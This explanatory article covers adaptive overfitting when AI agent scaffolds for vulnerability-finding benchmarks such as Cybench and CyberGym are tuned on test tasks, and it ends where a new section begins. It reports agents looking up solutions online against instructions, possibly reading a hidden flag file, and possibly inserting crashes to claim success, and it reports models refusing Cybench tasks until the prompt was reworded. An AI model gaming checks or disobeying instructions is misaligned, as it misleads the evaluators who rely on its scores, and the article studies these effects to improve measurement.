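# Tuning agent scaffolds and prompts on the test set in AI vulnerability-finding benchmarks

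## What vulnerability-finding benchmarks score and what a scaffold adds

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program behave insecurely, for example by reading memory it shouldn't. Since 2023 or so, researchers have measured how well AI agents find and exploit such flaws with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check for success. An agent consists of a language model, which produces text, and a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the fixed model that shape how it works on a task. Many researchers call the scaffold a "harness". Developers can raise an agent's score substantially by rewriting only the scaffold, and they often use benchmark results to decide what to change. If the published score comes from the same tasks that guided those changes, it may overstate how well the agent would do on a vulnerability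 that wasn't used in developing it.

### What counts as a solved task

The simplest way to score an agent comes from capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions. The organisers hide a secret string, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness in a program, website or file, and whoever submits the flag gets the points. A benchmark can reuse these puzzles almost unchanged, with a few lines of code to compare the agent's answer with the real flag. The code doesn't check how the agent got the flag, so an agent that remembers or guesses it scores the same as one that exploits the weakness.

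Publicly known vulnerabilities in real software often have CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) entries rather than flags. An entry gives one vulnerability an identifier, and as Yan explains in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, the US government's National Vulnerability Database adds a severity score from 0 to 10, a weakness category and a list of affected versions. Entries can lag behind discovery. For *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) reported 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities to the software's maintainers and had received four CVE entries by the time they wrote the paper.

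To score work on real software, a benchmark needs some other proof that the agent found the bug. This is usually a proof-of-concept input, a file that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the patched one. Benchmark builders compile both versions with a sanitizer, a set of extra checks that halts the program with an error report when, for example, it reads past the end of a buffer. The patched version must keep running because an input that crashes both versions probably didn't trigger the bug that the patch fixed. Wang and colleagues counted 759 inputs that crashed the patched program. Some of them had triggered real flaws that nobody had reported, including nine distinct ones still present in the latest versions, but the scoring rule still counts such inputs as failures. The score therefore measures how well an agent reproduces a particular bug, which is narrower than how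 well it finds bugs.

### Four benchmarks

InterCode-CTF is the easiest of the four benchmarks that scaffold developers in this field have used most. Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues built it for *Language Agents as Hackers* from 100 tasks in picoCTF, a competition for high-school students. Two of them assembled the set in six hours and took an average of 3.5 minutes to solve each task. An agent gets a reward of 1 for the correct flag and 0 if it runs out of turns. The original set-up allowed ten turns, and GPT-4 solved 40 tasks. Later users have dropped tasks that no longer work or that need internet access, but they haven't all dropped the same ones. Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, a packaged version, has 78 tasks, and other published results use 81 or 85, so percentages from different papers are not quite comparable.

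NYU CTF Bench is harder. Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) started with 568 challenges from New York University's annual CSAW competition and checked by hand that 200 of them, from 2017 to 2023, still worked. The tasks cover cryptography, forensics, binary exploitation, reverse engineering, web security and miscellaneous problems. The agent sees the description and files that a human contestant would have seen, but cannot read the field containing the flag. In the original experiments, a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. NYU CTF Bench is the only one of the four benchmarks with a separate development set, which has 55 further challenges that people can use to build an agent without biasing the score on the 200.

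*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) has 40 tasks, dating from 2022 to 2024, from four competitions aimed at professionals or near-professionals: HackTheBox, SekaiCTF, Glacier and HKCert. It grades each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The agent scores 1 if it finds the flag and 0 otherwise. An optional mode splits each task into intermediate questions and gives partial credit. With 40 tasks, each is worth 2.5 percentage points, and many of the differences between scaffolds that people discuss amount to one or two tasks.

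CyberGym drops flags for the crash test. Wang and colleagues drew 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously throws random inputs at software to see what breaks. (Each program under test needs a fuzz harness, a small piece of code that feeds the inputs in. Despite the name it has nothing to do with an agent's scaffold.) The vulnerabilities became public between January 2017 and April 2025, and the typical codebase has over a thousand files and nearly 400,000 lines. How hard a task is depends on what the agent receives:

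- At level 0 it gets the vulnerable code and nothing else.
- At level 1, the standard setting, it also gets a short text description of the vulnerability, with a median length of 24 words.
- Level 2 adds the error trace from a known crash, so the agent can see roughly where the program fails.
- Level 3 adds the patch and the patched code.

GPT-4.1 with OpenHands, a general-purpose coding scaffold, succeeded on about 9% of tasks when given the description (level 1) and 3.5% without it (level 0). The best result in the original paper was 22%, from GPT-5 with high reasoning effort on a 300-task subset. Scores have risen a lot since then.

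### One task, step by step

Yang and colleagues publish a run that shows what a scaffold does. The task is a forensics puzzle in which the flag is in a file called down-at-the-bottom.txt, somewhere in a compressed disk image. The scaffold puts the task description and instructions for issuing commands into a prompt. The model outputs a command to unpack the image. Control code extracts the command from the model's text, runs it in an isolated container and returns the output as an observation. The model's next commands make sure that a disk-analysis toolkit is available, list the partitions, search for the file name and print the file. Its sixth action submits the flag, and the environment confirms that it is correct.

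Zhang and colleagues write this loop as three steps for each turn *t*:

- Act: *r*ₜ, *a*ₜ = Act(*m*ₜ). From its memory *m*ₜ the agent produces a response *r*ₜ that contains an action *a*ₜ.
- Execute: *s*ₜ, *o*ₜ = Execute(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ). The action changes the state *s* of the environment and yields an observation *o*ₜ.
- Update: *m*ₜ₊₁ = Update(*m*ₜ, *r*ₜ, *o*ₜ). The response and the observation go into memory.

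The language model operates only in the Act step, and people design the rest of the scaffold. Memory is one example, because the model's only input is the text that the scaffold passes to it. The standard Cybench scaffold passes on the original prompt and the last three exchanges, so a password found ten turns ago is lost unless the agent copied it into its running notes. Submission also differs between benchmarks. In CyberGym, the agent can submit a candidate file, check whether the vulnerable program crashed, and try again within the same run. At the standard level, it isn't shown whether the patched program would also crash.

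### One round of tuning

A developer starts from a seed scaffold, the baseline version. She runs it on the benchmark, reads the logs of the failed runs, changes a prompt or a tool, and reruns it. She keeps the change if the score went up, then repeats the process.

Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, repeated this loop for weeks on 85 InterCode-CTF tasks. Their baseline allowed ten actions per task and cut every observation to 500 characters. With it, GPT-4o solved 26 tasks, given one attempt at each. The team saw in the logs that agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it, so they raised the limit to 12 and eventually to 30. Models also kept calling programs that the container lacked, so the team installed them. The team then changed the prompting, and a version with a written reasoning step before each action reached 83%.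 Adding a planning step by a stronger model, o1-preview, together with the longer turn limit and up to five attempts per task, brought the total to 81 of 85, or 95%. A more elaborate search over several branches at once did no better.

Some of these gains would surely carry over to other tasks, because an agent that has the flag but cannot submit it has a faulty set-up on any task. Turtayev and colleagues also installed a ready-made tool for a family of cryptography puzzles common in CTFs, which probably helps with other CTFs but less with ordinary software. Some of the smaller gains may be luck. When the team removed one component at a time from the final agent, taking out the planning step lowered the score by three tasks, and so did taking out the extra packages. But the team also noticed that an agent might solve a task on one try and fail it on the next with identical settings. A developer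 who keeps every change that raises the score by two or three tasks will keep some that did nothing, and the reported score will still include the lucky runs that made them look useful.

The remedy, in principle, is to divide the tasks into a development set, whose results the developer may look at while tuning, and a held-out set, whose results play no part in tuning or selection. If a developer picks the best of twenty finished scaffolds by their scores on a set of tasks, that set is no longer held out, just as if the developer had edited prompts against it. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026), which describes a system that rewrites scaffolds automatically, uses three sets for this reason: one to learn from, one to decide which versions to keep, and a final one whose results the optimizer never receives. Turtayev and colleagues describe no held-out set, so the 95% is a score on the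 tasks used to tune the agent.

### Adaptive overfitting and what resembles it

Adaptive overfitting is a rise in benchmark score that comes from choosing or revising a system in response to earlier results on the same tasks and does not carry over to new tasks. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* writes SR_D(*h*) for the success rate of scaffold *h* on a set of tasks D. With *h*₀ for the seed scaffold and D′ for a set of new tasks, the overfitting is the difference between two gains:

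[SR_D(*h*) − SR_D(*h*₀)] − [SR_D′(*h*) − SR_D′(*h*₀)]

Suppose tuning raises an agent's score from 30% to 50% on the benchmark and from 20% to 30% on new tasks. The agent gained 20 points on the benchmark but only 10 on the new tasks, so half of the benchmark improvement was overfitting. Comparing only the final scores, 50% and 30%, would put overfitting at 20 points instead of 10, because the new tasks are harder and the gap was already 10 points before tuning. This is why it is worth running the seed scaffold on the new tasks too.

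*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) points out that an optimizer with a large search budget and a fixed, finite set of tasks can find candidates that raise the measured score without improving performance elsewhere, and may even harm it. A human developer who tunes an agent using many logs can do the same, but more slowly.

Overfitting to a benchmark comes in two forms, which need different tests. The first, fit to the tasks, is overfitting to individual benchmark tasks. An example would be a hint about unusual disk images, added to the prompt because the agent kept failing one forensics task. Testing on new tasks from the same benchmark reveals this form. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports an example from outside security, in which automatic scaffold revision improved scores on the tasks it searched over but brought no significant gain on 34 held-out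 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work.

Fit to the benchmark format means tuning to features that all tasks of a benchmark share, such as its scoring program. Every standard CyberGym task describes the bug, often naming the faulty function, and asks for a single input file that sets off a sanitizer. A scaffold that always begins by searching the code for names in the description, and ignores flaws that a sanitizer cannot detect, would do better on all 1,507 tasks. It would also do better on held-out CyberGym tasks, so splitting the benchmark would not reveal the tuning. On a program that comes with no description, it would have nothing to search for. Only targets from outside the benchmark reveal this kind of tuning, so *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) tests its scaffolds both on held-out tasks and on five benchmarks that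 played no part in the first stage of tuning. The line between skill and fit to the format is blurry, because habits that suit CyberGym are useful if the agent's actual job will be to reproduce bugs from short descriptions.

Three other things raise scores in ways that look similar from outside.

Contamination means that benchmark tasks or their solutions were in the model's training data. Turtayev and colleagues suspected contamination when an agent stuck on one InterCode-CTF task occasionally submitted the flag for a different one.

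Solution lookup happens when an agent finds a published or leaked solution during the evaluation run. For instance, the competitions that Cybench takes its tasks from have public write-ups, so an agent with web search could find the answer to its task.

Repeated attempts raise the score without any change to the agent. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so a 20% chance per attempt becomes 89% over ten attempts. When Turtayev and colleagues allowed GPT-4 ten attempts instead of one with the baseline scaffold, the number of tasks it solved rose from 40 to 53 of 85.

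These effects can occur together, which complicates the most convincing test, running the scaffold on fresh targets. A fresh target is a task or vulnerability that was not public when the developer froze the scaffold. Fresh targets rule out contamination and make lookup much less likely, so a low score on them does not by itself prove adaptive overfitting. The benchmark score may have been high because the model remembered solutions. Comparing against the seed scaffold again helps, at least partly, to separate these explanations, because a model that remembers the old tasks should usually score higher on them with the seed scaffold too.

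### Why developers should tune at all

A poor scaffold makes a model look less capable than it is. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's abilities through prompts, tools and repeated attempts, and it is part of testing whether a model is dangerous. Some obstacles are easy to remove. In early trials, Zhang and colleagues found that some models refused Cybench tasks on ethical grounds, so they added a sentence to the prompt saying that this was a cybersecurity challenge. Without that sentence, the benchmark would have measured the models' willingness to do the tasks rather than their ability. Turtayev and colleagues cite a larger case, in which Google's Project Zero team redesigned the agent for a Meta benchmark and raised the score on buffer overflow tasks from 5% to 100%.

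*ReCreate* (2026) tries to measure how much of a model's ability scaffolds leave unused. On a set of ordinary coding issues, one model solved 184 under at least one of five scaffolds, but only 147 under the best single scaffold. The paper attributes the difference of 37 to the scaffolds. That probably overstates their effect, because five runs of one scaffold would also solve more issues in total than a single run, just as pass@5 exceeds pass@1. Still, the model solved only 52 issues under all five scaffolds, and luck alone is unlikely to explain a spread that wide.

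Also, no scaffold is best for every model. When the scaffold provided a persistent terminal session instead of running single commands, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on Cybench rose from 17.5% to 20%, while GPT-4o's fell from 17.5% to 10%, counting the best of three attempts in each case. Claude gained one task and GPT-4o lost three, so the exact figures are not reliable. But Zhang and colleagues found part of the reason in the logs, where GPT-4o repeatedly left out the newline character that makes a terminal execute a command. A developer who had tuned that scaffold on Claude alone would have had no reason to notice this and would have reported that GPT-4o was weaker at hacking.

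## How developers have tuned scaffolds on Cybench, CyberGym and similar benchmarks

Leaderboards rarely show how developers prepared their agents. Wang and colleagues' CyberGym leaderboard lists each entry's agent, model, number of trials, success rate, date and source, but not the tasks that guided the scaffold's design. Readers have to look for that in each developer's own account. Few accounts include all the relevant details: what the developer changed, which tasks they used to guide the changes, whether they kept other tasks aside, and which tasks produced the published score. The fullest account comes from depthfirst, a company that sells automated security analysis.

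### depthfirst's fifty development tasks

depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* describes how the company built an agent for level 1 of CyberGym, the standard setting. The engineers used only the 1,370 or so tasks that come from ARVO, a collection of old OSS-Fuzz bugs packaged in ready-to-run containers, because the remaining 130 have less consistent interfaces. They tuned on 50 of the ARVO tasks and scored the finished agent on the other 1,320.

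The engineers first compared models. The baseline agent solved about 22% of the development tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30% with GPT-5. With either model, it tended to write a plausible input, see that the program didn't crash, decide that the test set-up must be broken, and stop. The engineers rewrote the prompt to explain that inputs go to a fuzz harness with a sanitizer, which will crash if the input is right. The agent then kept trying, and the success rate rose to almost 38%.

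The engineers next moved the agent into the container where its inputs run and gave it a file editor and a tool for recompiling the program, so it could insert debug statements and see how far an input got before going wrong. This raised the rate only modestly, to about 41%, because the agent mostly ignored the new tools and kept guessing. The engineers then added a second agent only to trace the path from the fuzz harness to the flawed function and insert debug statements along it. This raised the rate to 48%. Letting the main agent hand small jobs to subagents, which kept its context short, raised it to about 51%. On the 1,320 other tasks, the finished system scored about 53%.

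An agent that can edit the program could also insert a crash and claim success. To prevent this, depthfirst checked every final input against the unmodified fuzz harness.

### How much fifty tasks can show

Three percentage points on 50 tasks is 1.5 tasks. No single run can score exactly 41% or 51% on 50 tasks, so depthfirst must have averaged several runs or rounded loosely. To estimate how much scores vary by chance, suppose that 40 of the 50 tasks have the same result in every run and the other ten each have an independent 50% chance of being solved. The number of tasks solved in one run then has a variance of 10 × ¼ = 2.5. The difference between two runs of the same scaffold has twice that variance, so its standard deviation is √5, or about 2.2 tasks (4.5 points).

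On those assumptions, the steps from 38% to 41% and from 48% to 51% could easily be luck. The two larger steps, of four tasks and three and a half tasks, probably aren't, but a few more coin-toss tasks would make me doubt them too.

 

Only the total increase from 30% to 51%, a gain of more than ten tasks, is clearly beyond chance. The account therefore supports the claim that the changes helped in combination, but it does not support ranking them.

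The other 1,320 tasks give a better test. If the engineers had fitted the scaffold to quirks of their 50 tasks, the score should have dropped on the rest, but it rose by two points. The whole 21-point gain therefore can't have come from overfitting, which would have left the agent at around 30% on the other tasks. A moderate amount of overfitting is still possible. A score near 50% on 50 tasks has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 points, so the development tasks could by chance have been as much as 14 points (two standard errors) harder than average. Subtracting the two-point rise leaves room for about 12 points of hidden overfitting. Running the baseline agent on the 1,320 tasks would have narrowed this range. Wang and colleagues estimate that a full CyberGym run without extended reasoning costs roughly $3,000.

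The two sets also share software. Ten projects supply more than a third of CyberGym's tasks, and depthfirst doesn't say that it kept all of a project's tasks in the same set. A trick that the engineers learned from one FFmpeg bug could help with other FFmpeg bugs in the test set, and those successes would count as success on new tasks.

The absence of a drop doesn't show whether depthfirst's changes are fitted to the benchmark's format, since all 1,370 tasks share that format. Some of the changes look more portable than others. People who debug programs routinely add print statements and recompile, and an agent could do the same with an unfamiliar program if it had the source code. The engineers also tell the agent in the prompt that a crashing input exists, which is true of every CyberGym task but not of all software. An agent that believes this might search indefinitely in a program that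 has no such input. The agent can also test up to 50 candidate inputs in one batch, which suits a benchmark with no penalty for failed inputs. depthfirst acknowledges in a footnote that it designed the system specifically for the CyberGym setting and that the result therefore isn't directly comparable with those of more generic agents.

The post's headline figure, a 90% improvement, compares 53% with the roughly 28% that Anthropic had reported for Sonnet 4.5, a different model. The relative improvement over depthfirst's own GPT-5 baseline is 77%, but even that figure compares results on 50 tasks with results on 1,320 different tasks.

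### From 20% to above 90%

CyberGym scores have since risen far above depthfirst's result. In the original paper of June 2025, the best result without extended reasoning was 17.9%, from Claude Sonnet 4 in the OpenHands scaffold. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reported 83.1% for the new model with one attempt per task. Anthropic's figures for its earlier models were 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 65% for Sonnet 4.6 and 67% for Opus 4.6. If Anthropic ran all four models in the same scaffold, the 32-point gain from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview came from the model.

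The claims above 90% come from systems with more elaborate scaffolds. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) introduced MDASH, which coordinates more than 100 specialised agents across several models, and in May Microsoft reported a CyberGym score of 88.45% for it. By 2 June the score was 96.55%, according to a press headline reproduced in Georgia Tech's *Taesoo Kim in Tech Times*. New models, a revised scaffold or both could account for this gain of about 120 tasks in three weeks. In *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, Microsoft credits leading security experts with tuning the system, but that description doesn't name the tasks they tuned it on.

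GPT-5 gives a better view of what scaffolds contribute, because several developers have run it on CyberGym. Two of the results below come from Wizwand's *Security Analysis on CyberGym*, a page that collects published scores, so they are less certain than the others:

- 7.7% in OpenHands with minimal reasoning effort, as measured by Wang and colleagues
- 22.0% in OpenHands with high effort, on a 300-task subset, also from Wang and colleagues
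- 39.4% in OpenHands with high effort, as listed by Wizwand
- about 53% in depthfirst's scaffold, on 1,320 tasks
- 60.2% in a scaffold called SageAgent with medium effort, as listed by Wizwand

The first two results show that changing a model setting can affect the score as much as extensive scaffold work. The second and third results are labelled with the same model, scaffold and effort level, but they differ by 17 points. The smaller sample doesn't explain this gap, since the standard error on 300 tasks is only about 2.4 points. Something that the leaderboard labels leave out must have differed, such as the time limit, the tools or the version of OpenHands.

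Tencent (2026) published a more deliberate comparison. Its system, Xuanwu Atuin AI, solved 1,265 of 1,506 tasks (84.0%) with GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Zhipu had reported 68.7% for the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding scaffold. The 15.3-point difference is about as large as the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. In Tencent's scaffold, a manager agent assigns work to subagents, written procedures guide each stage, and automatic reminders redirect an agent when it stalls or drifts off task.

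Some of the 15.3 points may not come from that design. A different company ran each evaluation, and Tencent gave its agents a debugger and a local copy of the vulnerable program. It also reran 162 attempts that had failed for technical reasons. It repeated another 127 because agents had looked things up online against instructions, which shows that a prompt does little to prevent solution lookup when the network is open. Tencent had a language model review every successful run for such lookups, then checked 50 of the approved runs by hand and found no more.

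Tencent says that it didn't design the system specifically for CyberGym, and it describes no development set. An initial run scored 85.1%, but after talking to the CyberGym team, the company found that part of the run had used feedback about the patched program, which is against the rules. Tencent replaced that feedback with a reviewer agent that judges whether a crash matches the described bug, and the score fell to 84.0%, a loss of about 17 tasks. The change made the result compliant, but Tencent designed the reviewer agent after a full pass over the test tasks, and to satisfy CyberGym's particular scoring rule.

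It may not be possible to split a score neatly into a model's share and a scaffold's share. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines CORE-Bench, a benchmark outside security, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two scaffolds. The outcomes still differed on 12 of the 39 tasks, with each scaffold solving six that the other failed. Some of that difference is surely run-to-run luck, but the paper also found that scaffolds led the same model to different solution strategies. depthfirst takes the simpler view that gains from models and gains from scaffolds add up, and cites Opus 4.5's 50% on CyberGym in support. That figure doesn't test this view, because it comes from Anthropic's evaluation and not from running Opus 4.5 in depthfirst's scaffold. The gains might not add up if, for example, a stronger model no longer needed the reminder that the fuzz harness works.

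Memorization may also have contributed to the rise. Wang and colleagues compared success rates on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after each model's knowledge cutoff and found no significant difference for four 2025 models. GPT-4.1 had the largest gap, 9.7% before and 5.6% after, with a p-value of about 0.1. The newest task dates from April 2025, so a 2026 model's training data probably covers the whole period, leaving no later tasks for comparison.

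### Faulty tasks near the top

A benchmark can stop being informative at scores well below 100%. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by depthfirst's engineers, describes CyberGym failures that had little to do with an agent's skill. Sometimes the description, the patch and the reference solution were inconsistent. In other cases, an input triggered a real bug that wasn't the intended one, or the sanitizer's report didn't match.

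When building CyberGym, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to remove vulnerabilities with uninformative descriptions. They then had people check 300 tasks, and 96% passed. If that rate holds for the whole benchmark, around 60 tasks have inadequate descriptions. The team also found 18 cases where the original patch had not fully fixed the bug, and replaced the patched version with a later one.

A little algebra shows why this matters most at the top. Let *f* be the share of faulty tasks, *q* the agent's success rate on sound tasks and *g* its success rate on faulty ones. Its score is then

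(1 − *f*)*q* + *fg*

If 5% of the tasks are faulty, an agent that solves 95% of the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones scores 90.25%. Another agent that solves just as many sound tasks, but also passes all the faulty ones through persistence or by guessing what the scoring program accepts, scores 95.25%. The five-point gap reflects no difference in their ability to reproduce a properly described bug. When agents score around 30% or 50%, five points are small compared with the differences between agents, but near the top they make up most of the difference.

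At 90% on 1,507 tasks, the standard error is under one point, so a five-point lead is statistically significant, but it may not reflect greater skill. MDASH's 96.55% leaves about 52 tasks unsolved, fewer than the 60 or so that may have poor descriptions, so it has probably solved some of those too. That could be skill, since an agent can sometimes find a bug without a usable description. It could also come from tuning to the benchmark, which depthfirst suspects is behind small differences in this range.

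Saturation can also hide large differences between models. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examines why some commentators judged GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview to be about equally capable. Scores on many of the benchmarks they compared were close to the maximum, so the April version of Mythos Preview showed little lead on them despite being much better at developing exploits. Cybench is also saturated. *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card, records that Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both solved all 35 Cybench tasks that Anthropic could run.

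### Tuning on capture-the-flag tasks

On the older CTF benchmarks, developers have more often tuned and scored their scaffolds on the same tasks. Turtayev and colleagues did so with their 85 InterCode-CTF tasks in 2024. NYU CTF Bench has 55 separate development challenges that can be used for tuning instead, but not everyone who works with the benchmark has used them.

Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, tuned D-CIPHER, a scaffold in which a planning agent delegates work to other agents. They kept its structure and varied the model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is; its top-p, which limits how unlikely those words may be; and its maximum response length. To save money, they used CTFTiny, a set of 50 tasks they picked from NYU CTF Bench. They used the same 50 tasks to find the best settings and to report how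 well those settings did.

With Claude Sonnet 4, the team found a peak in each of the three sweeps, at a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 1.0 and 4,096 tokens. They attribute the temperature peak to the value of creative reasoning and the token peak to a balance between too little room and too much. But all three values are D-CIPHER's defaults, and the score at each peak is the same, 38 of 50, so the three sweeps seem to share the result of one run. If that run was lucky, it would produce all three peaks by itself. Most of the other top-p settings scored 32 to 34, and luck could explain at least part of the gap from 38.

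GPT-4.1 solved 21 tasks with either the best temperature or the best top-p, against 20 with the defaults, so tuning these settings helped very little. Doubling the maximum length cut its score from 20 to 10, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. Claude did best with the untuned defaults, so tuning didn't inflate its reported score.

The choice of tasks is a subtler form of reuse. Shao and colleagues selected tasks by how many of 12 earlier configurations had solved each one, leaving out those that were trivial or hopeless. All 12 were versions of D-CIPHER or of CRAKEN, another scaffold from an overlapping group of researchers, so D-CIPHER's past results influenced which tasks it was tested on. This doesn't necessarily favour D-CIPHER, but Claude's 76% on CTFTiny is not an estimate of its score on all 200 tasks.

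Tuning is harder to trace in EnIGMA+, a revised version of another CTF scaffold, EnIGMA. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built it in *Cyber-Zero* to evaluate models that they had trained on simulated hacking sessions. They replaced EnIGMA's limit of $3 per task with a limit of 40 turns, ran the tasks in parallel, and switched to a simpler method of summarising long outputs because decompiled programs were overflowing some models' memory. They kept write-ups from the benchmarks' own competitions out of the training data, but they don't say on which tasks they noticed the overflow. The risk that this tuning distorted the results is probably small, because the changes only affect how the scaffold runs tasks and handles output, and the paper mainly compares models before and after training in the same scaffold.

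Zhuo and colleagues also repaired faults in 6% of the tasks in existing CTF benchmarks and dropped 17 tasks they couldn't get to run, leaving 323 across InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench. Scores from before and after such repairs are not strictly comparable, and a developer could mistake the effect of the repairs for that of a new scaffold.

Wang and colleagues ran two scaffolds made for CTFs, EnIGMA and the standard Cybench agent, on CyberGym alongside two general coding scaffolds, OpenHands and OpenAI's Codex CLI. All four used GPT-4.1 and cost about $2 per task. Their success rates were similar, so the CTF scaffolds had no visible advantage when the task was to produce crashes rather than find flags. This is consistent with those scaffolds being fitted to the CTF benchmark format, but the evidence would be stronger with results for all four on a CTF benchmark under the same budget.

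### One model in five scaffolds

The most direct comparison of scaffolds on Cybench comes from Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran five scaffolds on 33 Cybench tasks, all with the company's alias2-mini model. Claude Code and Codex CLI each solved 15 tasks. Mistral Vibe, another general coding scaffold, and GCAI, a small scaffold built by the company, each solved 10. CAI, the company's older security framework, solved 7.

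A language model tuned the GCAI scaffold by rewriting its code in a loop. In each round, the model changed the code with one of eight aims, including "CTF-specific patterns" and flag detection. A program then ran the new version on what the paper calls "the cybench training items" and scored it, with 70% of the weight on tasks solved and 15% each on speed and number of steps. The new version replaced the old one only if it scored strictly higher, so a worse scaffold could replace a better one after a lucky run.

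Cybench has no official training set. The paper doesn't specify which tasks the rewriting loop used or whether they overlap with the 33 evaluation tasks, so GCAI's 10 solves may include tasks it was tuned on. It also gives no result for GCAI before the rewriting, so the gain from tuning is unknown. Even though GCAI was tuned on Cybench tasks, it did worse on Cybench than two general coding tools that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used largely unmodified.

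Even the spread from 7 to 15 isn't due only to scaffold design. CAI stops when a run has cost $10, and its 33 runs cost $727 in total, while Claude Code's cost $5,122. Each scaffold had one run per task, but GCAI starts over after 300 turns without a flag, so it may get several attempts where another scaffold gets one. The paper emphasizes that four scaffolds together solved 17 tasks, more than any one of them. But alias2-mini had solved 16 of the same 33 in a separate test with three attempts per task, so most of the benefit of combining scaffolds may come from the extra attempts.

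The paper's numbers also conflict. Its main results list 17 tasks solved by the four scaffolds combined and 7 by CAI alone, while an appendix table lists 29 and 19. The main results postdate a fix to the anti-cheating measures, which include hiding a file that contains the flags. Perhaps the appendix table predates the fix, in which case some agents may have been reading the answers. The discrepancy is larger than any difference between scaffolds in the main results.

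### The cases side by side

The table lists what each developer has disclosed about tuning. "Undisclosed" means that the developer's account doesn't give the information; it doesn't imply that the developer tuned on the test tasks.

| Developer and benchmark | What changed | Tasks used for tuning | Separate test tasks | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtayev and colleagues, InterCode-CTF | Turn limit, tools, prompts, planning step, number of attempts | The 85 scored tasks | None described | 81 of 85 |
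| Shao and colleagues, CTFTiny | Temperature, top-p, response length in D-CIPHER | The 50 scored tasks | None | 38 of 50 (Claude Sonnet 4), 21 of 50 (GPT-4.1) |
| Zhuo and colleagues, three CTF benchmarks | Turn limit, summaries and parallel runs in EnIGMA+ | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 33.4% on average for the best trained model |
| depthfirst, CyberGym | Prompt, recompiling, extra agents | 50 tasks | About 1,320 tasks | About 53% |
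| Tencent, CyberGym | Feedback replaced by a reviewer agent; earlier changes undisclosed | Undisclosed, but a full run came before the final one | None described | 84.0% |
| Microsoft, CyberGym | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 88.45%, later 96.55% |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, Cybench | All of GCAI's code, by automatic rewriting | Unspecified "training items" | Overlap undisclosed | 10 of 33 |

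Only depthfirst reports a score on tasks it clearly kept out of tuning. None of the seven reports scores for both the seed scaffold and the tuned one on such tasks, so readers cannot calculate how much of each gain was adaptive overfitting.

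## What the theory of adaptive data analysis says about a reused test set

Adaptive data analysis is the study of how reliable results are when people choose their next analysis after seeing earlier results on the same data. Most of its theorems concern averages over a population, which an analyst estimates from a sample through a series of questions that may depend on earlier answers. In a benchmark, the tasks are the sample, and a scaffold's success rate on all such tasks is one of the averages. Some of the results below concern prediction contests, which are a special case of this setup. The theory includes bounds on how much a score on reused tasks can differ from the score on new ones. It also includes attacks, which are cases built deliberately to show how large that difference can get.

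### Picking the best of twenty

Reusing a test set inflates scores even when the developer learns nothing from it. Suppose she writes twenty scaffolds, each of which would solve 50% of an endless supply of similar tasks. She runs each once on the same 40 tasks and reports the highest score. If all outcomes are independent, a single score has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or 7.9 points. On average, the highest of twenty draws from a bell curve is about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so she can expect to report about 65%. On CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, the standard deviation is only 1.3 points, and the expected highest score is about 52%.

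Some of the 15 extra points on 40 tasks may be run-to-run luck, where the agent solved tasks that it would fail on the next run. Rerunning the winner on the same tasks removes this part. The rest comes from these 40 tasks happening to suit the winner, and a rerun doesn't remove it.

The split between luck and fit depends on how repeatable the outcomes are. If a scaffold solves task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the variance of one outcome is the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), which is luck, plus the variance of *p*ᵢ across tasks, which is fit. Suppose a scaffold has a 90% chance on half of the tasks and a 10% chance on the others, and the halves are chosen at random for each scaffold. Luck then contributes 0.09 to the variance and fit contributes 0.16, so a rerun on the same tasks would remove about 5 of the 15 points, and the other 10 or so would disappear only on new tasks. If every scaffold had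 a 50% chance on every task, a rerun would remove all 15.

The least realistic assumption in this example is that the scaffolds are independent, since scaffolds around one model tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Suppose all twenty solve the same 15 tasks, all fail another 15, and each has an independent 50% chance of solving each of the remaining ten. The winner's score is then inflated by about 7 points on average, instead of 15. Picking the best of twenty small variations on one prompt therefore inflates a score less than picking the best of twenty different designs.

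### Scaffolds fixed in advance

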